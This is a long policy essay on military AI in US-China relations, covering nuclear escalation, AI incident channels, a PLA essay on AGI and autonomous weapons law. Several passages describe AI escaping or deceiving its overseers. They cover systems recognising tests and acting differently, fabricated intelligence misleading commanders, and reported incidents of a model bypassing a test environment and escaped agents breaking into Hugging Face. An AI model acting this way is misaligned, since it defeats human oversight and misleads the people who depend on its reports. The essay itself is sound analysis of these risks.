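Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and its enemy destroys every launcher it finds. If the enemy finds half of them, 50 missiles remain. A missile defence that stops 60 percent lets 20 through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If AI helps the enemy find 95 launchers, five missiles remain and two get through. The country's leaders might then decide to launch on warning of an attack rather than wait and lose nearly all their missiles, which would make a false warning far more dangerous.

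Leaders have to guess how many of their launchers an enemy can find. Saalman writes that the mere possibility that an enemy could find them has encouraged states to adopt faster means of retaliation and more offensive postures. She also suggests that China's interest in unmanned swarms reflects its concern that an American strike could destroy its command system.

A conventional war could also become nuclear because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao lists dual-capable missiles, bombers and shared communications satellites as examples, and considers it often technically impossible to separate the nuclear systems from the conventional ones. Suppose that American targeting software searches for the communications centre whose loss would most disrupt China's conventional missile units, and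 proposes attacking one that carries a great deal of traffic. If orders to nuclear units pass through the same centre, Chinese leaders may take its destruction for the beginning of a nuclear first strike. The software could make this proposal without being programmed to attack nuclear command, because China keeps secret which traffic is nuclear and the software would lack that information.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such fears are exaggerated because no leader will let a machine decide on a launch. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to give up such decisions, and China's "Chairman Responsibility System" keeps operational authority over nuclear weapons at the top. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would launch missiles by itself, but in the three cases above, a human leader gives the order after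 machines have affected what he believes or how long he has to decide.

Jiang reports that some Chinese experts recommend a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans only to retaliate needs a simpler NC3 system and can wait longer before responding, provided that its missiles will survive an attack. Such a policy would relieve the time pressure more than any improvement in software. It also favours Beijing, which has made the pledge, over Washington, which has not. Rivals find the pledge hard to verify because a missile that can retaliate can also strike first. Jiang also asks whether both sides could accept the opposing view that, with AI, a pre-emptive strike guarantees victory. Some PLA writers call a similar idea the "eternal winning mechanism".

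### Promises to keep people in charge

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees the agreement as a sign of a growing international consensus.

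RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, however, that the statement refers only to decisions to use nuclear weapons and not to AI elsewhere in NC3. Both governments can therefore keep the promise while using AI to detect attacks, assess intelligence and search for the other side's missiles.

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI-related crises in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings offered the group a framework that divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The initiation may be a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or a government's decision to use AI provocatively. The response may bring in more AI systems, which can also fail. Sisson admits that nobody can yet estimate how probable such crises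 are, so governments cannot rank them by risk.

Colin Kahl makes more practical suggestions in his reply. The two countries could notify each other of exercises with swarms and other autonomous systems. They could also require a person to explicitly approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when their ships or aircraft shadow each other. That rule would help in the case of the frigate and the destroyer, but navies would hesitate to apply it to defences that have less than a minute to stop a missile. Kahl also warns that limits on AI in drones or satellites would be very hard to verify.

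In May 2026, Jiang also proposed that China and the United States promise not to attack or feed false data to the AI in each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems. He said they should ban unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons, beginning with the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and agree on procedures for accidents with unmanned equipment, perhaps like those for investigating air crashes. He also wanted kill switches and parallel systems, so that one failure could not disable everything. He suggested that Chinese diplomats could raise the subject with Pakistan, and American diplomats with India.

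The proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in September 2026 focus on cyber attacks. According to BOL News, Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on another country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems without human authorisation, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. Neither government has formally adopted these ideas.

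Such a rule would apply to the first automated strike in a chain only if both governments counted it as an attack. In the radar example, the Chinese software disabled a foreign server to protect its own network, and its designers would call that defence. Jiang also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", because without one each country could claim to have it while allowing very different degrees of autonomy. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that years of work on a shared US–China glossary had not produced an agreed text. The Chinese side had begun to explain more concretely what it meant by "meaningful human control", a term the American side did not use. Sun adds that even a clear definition is not enough, because in many systems the human role is a formality.

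### From unofficial proposals to an AI channel

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in the United States in September. American officials announced plans for an incident line before Xi's visit to Washington that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two-day summit there ended without a formal AI agreement.

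Within a day or so, both governments published statements confirming a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text limits the channel to military incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If Beijing confirms this account, the promise would go well beyond nuclear weapons.

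The rule's wording would still leave out most of a chain of automated responses, because disabling a server or jamming a radar is hardly a major military operation. The rule might apply only when one side was about to fire missiles, and by then automated responses would have convinced both sides that they were under attack.

On the same day as their bilateral meeting, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with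 more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Xi did propose a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers.

### Whether anyone will answer

Xi's proposal seems inconsistent with Beijing's record. China suspended military communication channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials did not take calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but have rarely used the line since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

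According to American officials cited by Bresnick, China deliberately uses both risky manoeuvres and unanswered telephone calls to press the United States into changing its operations near China. A government that believes it can control a crisis and gain from it has little reason to reassure the other side quickly. The Chinese specialists who doubt that a crisis can be controlled therefore have an argument for answering the calls, though no Chinese leader has publicly adopted it.

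The new AI channel also has problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for agreed grades of risk, deadlines for reporting and consequences for a side that fails to report.

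Taiwan's UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. The trade link may help the talks survive a quarrel between the armed forces. But the officials in charge deal with tariffs and finance, so an alert about a clash in the Taiwan Strait would still have to reach the officers who control the weapons.

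Chinese and American officers have also held their own talks. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement about avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The two sides have also promised to finish a memorandum on the subject. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval and air officers then met to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Such meetings introduce people who may one day have to call each other, but China has cancelled them before when it was angry.

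Even a hotline call that is answered promptly may come too late. If officials need 20 minutes to reach each other, two systems exchanging a reply every 30 seconds will have sent 40 by then. The officer who answers may not know why his own software acted. The caller may also doubt that the voice is real, so Kahl wants both countries to agree on ways to verify voices and texts. A hotline can stop a fast exchange only if the systems on both sides pause long enough for someone to use it. Neither government has announced an agreement on such a pause, and an army that expects to lose by pausing will want proof that the other side has stopped too.

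## The fear of an AI more capable than its commanders

Pausing an automated exchange so that officers can examine their software's proposals would help little if the software understood the war better than they did, because they could not tell a good proposal from a bad one. Rong and Hu, two scholars at the PLA's National Defense University, discussed this possibility in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), which *PLA Daily* gave a full page on 21 January 2025.

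Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the university's College of Joint Operations. Hu, a professor and engineer who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he is unlikely to be hostile to military software. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military awards. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

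"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the newspaper's editors define as human-level intelligence. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, software that is useful in many industries even if it is far less capable than a person. Outsiders who overlook the second meaning can misread Chinese policy. The essay's translator, who posted an annotated, AI-assisted English version on the forum LessWrong in 2026, thinks Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation made this mistake when he argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025, for example, sets targets of 70 percent AI adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

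Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI", which the translator takes as a sign that they mean human-level AI. But they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", although the models of January 2025 fell short of the editors' definition. Their arguments are therefore partly about software that armies already had and partly about AI that nobody had built.

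### Better information and the temptation to strike first

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Some scholars infer that AGI will make war rarer by reducing such mistakes. Rong and Hu accept that AGI can improve intelligence and prevent many miscalculations, but they expect its opacity and people's lack of experience with it to create an "artificial intelligence fog". They also fear that precise predictions will make leaders overconfident enough to gamble.

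Political scientists often describe war as a failed bargain, which offers a way to test the claim. Suppose two countries dispute an island worth 100 points, and each would suffer losses worth 10 points in a war, whoever won. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 points from fighting, and no division of the island gives both that much. If better intelligence lowers both estimates to 55 percent, each expects only 45 points from fighting, and they can agree on a division.

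AGI prevents this war only if it brings the two estimates closer together. It could also push them further apart, since each army would know how good its own AI was but would have to guess about the enemy's. Rong and Hu add that inexperience makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. A government that makes this mistake may concede too easily, or attack before the enemy can use its supposed advantage.

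They think the second reaction is a serious danger. In their view, AGI favours the attacker, so the best defence becomes striking first. A contributor to *PLA Daily* made much the same argument in 2020 without mentioning AGI. The contributor imagined an AI that, as soon as a war began, would lock on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and quickly plan strikes on them. The other side would have less time to respond, and both sides would be more tempted to move first.

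The temptation to attack first depends on how much worse it is to be attacked. Suppose a government loses nothing if there is peace, 20 points if it attacks first, and 60 if it is attacked. It does better to wait as long as it thinks an attack is less than one-third likely. If AGI makes surprise attacks so effective that the victim loses 200 points, that threshold falls to one in ten. Suspicion too weak to cause an attack before could then start a war that neither side wanted.

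Rong and Hu offer little support for the claim that AGI favours the attacker beyond the speed of autonomous weapons and the size of swarms. The same AI could improve air defence. Missiles that survive a first strike would also make striking first much less tempting, because they would raise the attacker's losses.

The two authors also expect AGI weapons to spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical ones, and they expect countries that have fallen behind to use immature versions. Software that anyone can copy could plausibly spread that easily, but developing the most capable AI takes enormous computing power. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

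### Who may fire the deterrent

Rong and Hu see a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent, the way states use nuclear weapons. If AGI is not allowed to fire weapons by itself, they write, its deterrent effect is much weaker. If it is allowed to, people have given life-and-death decisions to a machine that lacks empathy and leaves almost no room for bargaining. They mention the 2024 wargame by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, in which language models launched nuclear attacks.

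Human authority weakens deterrence less than the first half of the dilemma implies. Nuclear weapons have deterred attacks for decades while people kept the authority to fire them. An enemy has to believe that retaliation will come, but it need not come within seconds if the weapons can survive until someone gives the order. Human authority weakens deterrence mainly where a few seconds decide the outcome, as they may in a fight between two swarms.

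Some American writers go further than Rong and Hu. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030 any army that insists on keeping people in or even on the loop will lose. If governments believe this, they will give machines the authority to fire, regardless of their views on deterrence.

The other half of the dilemma is more convincing. An enemy has good reason to fear a machine that will certainly retaliate, but the machine will also retaliate after a false alarm. It is a poor tool for war situation control, because it leaves a commander little chance to lower the pressure. AGI is also difficult to display. A country can test a missile in public, but if it shows what its AI can do, the enemy may learn how to counter it.

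Other PLA-affiliated researchers are more hopeful. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describe these researchers' argument that AI can strengthen deterrence by helping a government read its opponent, send clearer signals and decide faster. The researchers also admit that opaque AI makes it hard for rivals to assess each other and may encourage them to attack first, and they call for new arms control. Morris and Gao see an "ongoing debate within the PLA", but they base this on only two publications, whose authors agree about many of the dangers.

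### A supervisor who understands less than the machine

An AGI that obeyed every order could still cause all of these problems, but Rong and Hu also ask whether people could supervise an AI that surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They add that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI. Rong and Hu leave the matter open, calling it "a question worthy of deep reflection".

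Hinton's observation is not a proof, and he has himself offered an exception, a mother whose baby controls her. Organisations also control people who are more capable than their supervisors. Some of the Party's political commissars in PLA units know much less about fighting than the commanders they serve beside. A commissar does not need to win an argument about tactics, because other officers report to him on the commander, who has a career to lose. An AI has no career, and if the reports about it come from other AI systems, the supervisor has to judge those too.

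A right of veto may not help a commander when the AI is much more accurate than he is. If the two make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions independently, and the AI gets 990 right and the commander 800, they will disagree 206 times on average, and the AI will be right in 198 of those cases. A commander who knows these odds will give way every time, including the eight times when he is right. If the AI were only as accurate as he is, they would disagree 320 times on average and he would be right in half of those cases, so it would make sense to argue.

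If a weapon's only faults are unintended errors, greater accuracy makes people safer, and a commander who follows the better AI makes fewer mistakes. Greater ability becomes dangerous when the AI pursues a purpose different from his, because it helps the AI achieve that purpose, and a long record of success would persuade him to stop checking. Testing is also less reassuring, because a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave differently in a real war.

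A commander will also tend to look for the mistakes a human officer would make. Wang and colleagues found Chinese scholars who worry that AI will make unhuman errors, which users overlook because such errors are hard to imagine. These scholars were writing about ordinary decision aids, and the problem would be worse with an AI whose correct plans were also hard to follow.

Nobody has yet had to supervise an AGI in a war, but AI systems have already got past some of their controls. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A month earlier, escaped OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Neither case involved weapons or an AI beyond human understanding, but both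 suggest that a system can find gaps in its controls long before it surpasses people in everything.

Rong and Hu also describe how commanders could lose control even if no machine disobeys. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that computers would not need to send killer robots, because they could get people to pull the trigger. An AI that writes intelligence reports could invent an enemy build-up, and a general would then order an attack on his own authority. The attack would still satisfy any rule that a human must approve the use of force.

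Rong and Hu do not distinguish between an AI that deceives people for its own purposes and people who use AI to deceive others. They mention "malicious intent" and deepfakes, but both require only a human propagandist. A government can fight propaganda with better intelligence and independent sources, but these help much less against a deceptive AI that also selects the sources.

### Human control without a method

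Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values (AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what people want). They say people cannot hand all ethical and political decisions to AI, because it will not develop "human nature", by which they mean judgement formed by culture, history and values. But they also want the PLA to "boldly embrace" AGI and to study it so as not to fall behind.

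Their reasons for human control are weak. One is that people may misuse AI in a moment of passion. The translator finds this strange, since it is an argument for controlling the people. The other is that human training leaves AI with some bias. Neither reason addresses Hinton's concern. If people cannot control something more intelligent than themselves, a rule requiring them to control it will have no effect.

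Rong and Hu call for stronger oversight but do not propose specific methods, such as limiting which weapons an AGI can reach or refusing to use one until the PLA's engineers can check its plans by some independent means. They name two priorities for the coming period: learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. The second gives the PLA a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to work out how to control its own AGI. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang adds that nobody can stop technological development and that those who see its potential will be better placed to win.

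The essay also leaves open whose values an AGI should have. A PLA commander is supposed to follow the Party, but an AI aligned to human values in general might refuse a Party order. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian authorities regulate what AI may say about the army. They suggest that the PLA may simply assume any military AI will be loyal, which is a large assumption if the AI might surpass its supervisors.

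Most of the evidence for the fear comes from abroad, including the American wargame and the views of Hinton, Harari and Blainey. Rong and Hu mistakenly attribute the wargame to Cornell University, which runs the website where the paper first appeared. The translator notes that press coverage often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have known the study only from the press. Hu designed wargames for the PLA, but the essay contains no result from a Chinese one. The PLA may keep such results secret, or it may have had none. The essay shows that a senior Chinese military scholar took the fear seriously enough to publish it, but it offers no new evidence that the fear is justified.

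### What PLA authors wrote afterwards

The translator found no follow-up to the essay. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical questions, such as how to deploy models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, what to buy and how to connect sensors with command posts. On 23 January 2025, two days after the essay appeared, the same *PLA Daily* column carried Gao and Chen's article on automating the kill chain.

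Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications from January 2024 to July 2025 and found "little attention" to "uncontrolled AI agency". Many came from engineering journals on subjects like missiles and automatic control, which are unlikely to publish essays on superintelligence. But they also searched the military press, and the period they covered includes January 2025. They can't say why PLA authors neglect the subject. These writers may not see the risk, or they may discuss it only in classified journals or leave it to civilian specialists.

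Later articles mostly show the same shift toward practical questions. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту* (InternetUA, 2026) describes two articles in the journal *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, director of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to create optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from his university and from NUDT want people and machines to make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information.

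A *PLA Daily* article of 24 October 2026 on understanding the trend of military intelligentization opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. Engels meant that generals have to adapt to new weapons even if they dislike them, not that they could lose control of the weapons.

Official and military writers still discuss human control. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), and he mentioned *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. The *PLA Daily* contributor who warned about sycophancy that June, in the article Liu reported, described a modest version of Harari's danger. In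 the articles Lim counted, writers insist more and more often that the commander decides. But a commander can have full authority over a system and still not understand it. Rong and Hu raised this problem, and later authors have not visibly pursued it.

### Civilian rules on AI that breaks loose

Chinese civilian authorities have discussed loss of control more explicitly than the army has. In September 2024, China released an AI safety framework under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Straits Times reports that the framework does not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. This goes further than Rong and Hu, who worry about people's ability to supervise AGI but do not describe how it might seize power.

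The CAC released an expanded version in September 2025. It warns that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then begin to gather resources and seek power. It also includes the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

In May 2026 the regulator and other authorities issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. The guidelines are more concrete than anything in Rong and Hu's essay, but they also depend on users being able to judge those decisions.

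Nothing published shows that any of this binds the PLA. The CAC supervises civilian companies, and China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission's own rules. A broader AI law could change this division between civilian and military rules, and a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into such a law.

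Xi leads both the civilian government and the army, so his statements carry weight in both. In July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The same month, at a Politburo study session, he called for wider use of autonomous technology and AI in defence, according to InternetUA. The statements are compatible if the army can have more autonomous weapons and still control them, but he did not explain in either how it would do so.

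Some civilian safeguards could reach the PLA through the commercial models it adapts. If a Chinese company builds an agent that stops when it detects improper behaviour, the PLA may get that function along with the model. Military engineers can remove it, though, and would have reason to if it might interrupt an attack.

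## The Western debate on lethal autonomous weapons

Chinese military authors mostly ask whether an autonomous weapon will work and whether its commander can still control it. Much of the Western debate starts with whether a machine should decide to kill a person at all, even if the weapon works perfectly. Campaigners, lawyers, engineers, strategists and governments disagree on this, and in 2026 a related dispute reached the American courts.

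### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. They want a treaty banning weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

Some of their reasons concern human dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that anyone who takes a life should understand that the victim is a human being and be able to decide against killing him. Software can do neither, because it kills when a pattern in its sensor data scores above a threshold. On this view, the killing is wrong however accurate the software is.

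Critics answer that people killed by ordinary weapons often receive no more consideration. An artillery crew fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away and never sees who is there. Campaigners reply that the crew can at least refuse to fire. The objection that rejecting autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity alone could mean accepting more deaths is harder to answer. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a battle and machines would kill 60, that would mean 40 more civilian deaths. Many campaigners doubt that such machines will ever exist, so they seldom rely on dignity alone.

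The legal argument is about whether machines can make the judgements that the laws of war require. An attacker must distinguish civilians from soldiers, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian losses are excessive compared with the military advantage. Distinguishing civilians from soldiers is partly a matter of recognition, at which machines may improve. Better recognition would not settle how to weigh lives against military advantage, because the law gives no formula for comparing them.

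Campaigners argue that a person must judge, at the time of each attack, whether the deaths it would cause are excessive for what the attack would achieve. Suppose a drone finds a fuel lorry parked beside a house with five people inside. In the morning the lorry is one of a hundred and destroying it would achieve little, but by evening it carries the last fuel for a counterattack. Software might count the people correctly, but whether five deaths are excessive depends on the course of the battle and on a moral judgement about which reasonable officers could disagree.

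American government lawyers reply that the law binds people, not machines, and that a commander can make the judgement before launch and restrict the weapon to places and times in which it will remain valid. This is plausible for a missile searching for warships on the open sea, but much less so for a drone over a town, where a street may fill with civilians within minutes. Much of the legal dispute is therefore about how long a human judgement remains valid.

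The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

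Defenders of autonomous weapons think the commander is obviously responsible for the deaths the weapons cause, since he chose to use one he could not fully predict. But to convict him, prosecutors would usually have to prove that he intended the deaths or knowingly took an unjustified risk, and a commander who used an approved weapon according to its manual did neither. His government may still owe compensation, since states are responsible for what their forces do.

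Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, for example when a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a school. Autonomy would make such cases more common because it moves more of the decisions that kill people into software, where an error may not be any one person's fault.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, proposed a treaty in May 2021 that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. One ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Another would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

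The ICRC would let states keep other autonomous weapons but restrict their use. States could use them only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. They would also have to limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off in time.

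Two existing weapons illustrate where the ICRC would draw the line. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, finds radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch, and dives into them. It attacks objects that are military by nature, so it could remain legal if its flight time and search area were limited enough. The Turkish Kargu-2 can use facial recognition to identify and target individuals without an operator, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024). The ICRC would forbid using it that way. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such modes in combat.

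A ban on attacking people avoids the hardest recognition problem, since the weapon never has to tell a soldier from a civilian or detect that a wounded man has stopped fighting. But people still die when a weapon attacks a crewed vehicle. The effect of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how predictable a weapon must be. A strict standard would rule out most neural networks in weapons, because nobody can explain their individual decisions, while a loose one would require only a good average score in tests.

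The requirement for supervision would be costly in combat, because it would rule out swarms that fight on without a radio link.

### The claim that machines could kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, starting from how soldiers behave. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

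Arkin attributes much of this behaviour to fear, anger and the wish for revenge. A robot has none of these and no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a roadblock may shoot at a car that fails to stop. A robot could wait until someone in the car opens fire, because the army would lose only a machine. The robot could also record the soldiers beside it and report any crimes they commit.

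Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program placed between the software that chooses an action and the weapon that carries it out. The governor checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any attack that breaks them. Arkin would use robots only for narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, and he has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that the robots behave better than people.

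The governor cannot correct errors in the information it receives. If the recognition software labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, the governor will permit an attack on the bus. Arkin's robot at the roadblock is safer only because its designers programmed it to wait. An army that wanted to protect its expensive robots could program them to fire first.

Still, the argument is a challenge for campaigners because it makes part of the dispute factual. If tests in realistic conditions showed that a robot harmed far fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same situation, the legal objection would be much weaker, though the dignity objection would be unaffected.

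### Accidents and arms races

Western strategists tend to worry more about what happens between states than about who makes the decision. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, divides the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks. The Air Force also wanted to know whether restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage against rivals who did not share it. Chinese writers on escalation describe some of the same strategic risks, such as a "flash war" between automated systems.

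Simmons-Edler and his colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make the world more violent even if they spare civilians. A government that invades with robots loses fewer soldiers and therefore faces less opposition at home. Great powers may also be more willing to risk small clashes with each other, some of which will escalate. A weaker country that cannot kill enough of the invader's soldiers to deter an attack may turn to terrorism and assassination instead. By this argument, better weapons make the problem worse because the invader loses even fewer soldiers.

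If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths per war by 30 percent but wars became 50 percent more frequent, total civilian deaths would rise by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The two effects would cancel out if wars became about 43 percent more frequent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Using unmanned aircraft can make a clash easier to start, but some evidence suggests it can also make one easier to end. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, explaining that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

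Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield, disclose where they deploy autonomous weapons and agree on permissible levels of autonomy. They think the time for a complete ban is passing. They also warn that "human in the loop" is losing its meaning, because it can now describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

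### What the American rule requires

The United States has had a public rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon considerable discretion. American diplomats have explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A person can also exercise that judgement before the attack rather than during it, by deciding which weapon to send, where, when and against what kind of target.

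Suppose an officer sends a drone to spend 30 minutes searching a valley for enemy radars. He knows the valley, has reason to think that civilians have left, and has seen the drone's test results. The drone finds a radar and attacks it without anyone's approval. This can satisfy the directive, even though the officer is out of the loop after launch. A human-in-the-loop rule would require someone to approve that particular attack.

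The directive aims above all to make "unintended engagements" rare. The definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Human dignity is not part of the definition. The listed causes, nearly all of which a Chinese engineer would recognise, include jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

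Senior Pentagon officials must approve new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the official responsible for research in the first and the official responsible for acquisition in the second. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether operators can understand its controls and whether it complies with the laws of war.

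Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group collects the information for the senior reviewers, who still make the decision.

Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that protect drones from such attacks.

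The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The report must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The 30 days begin when the Pentagon grants the waiver, so a weapon could already be in combat when the committees learn of the waiver.

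### The revision that Trump ordered in 2026

An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the directive's 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year as AI improves. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could bring a major change in policy.

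The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the American rule. Trump's memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so parts of the policy may change without outsiders noticing.

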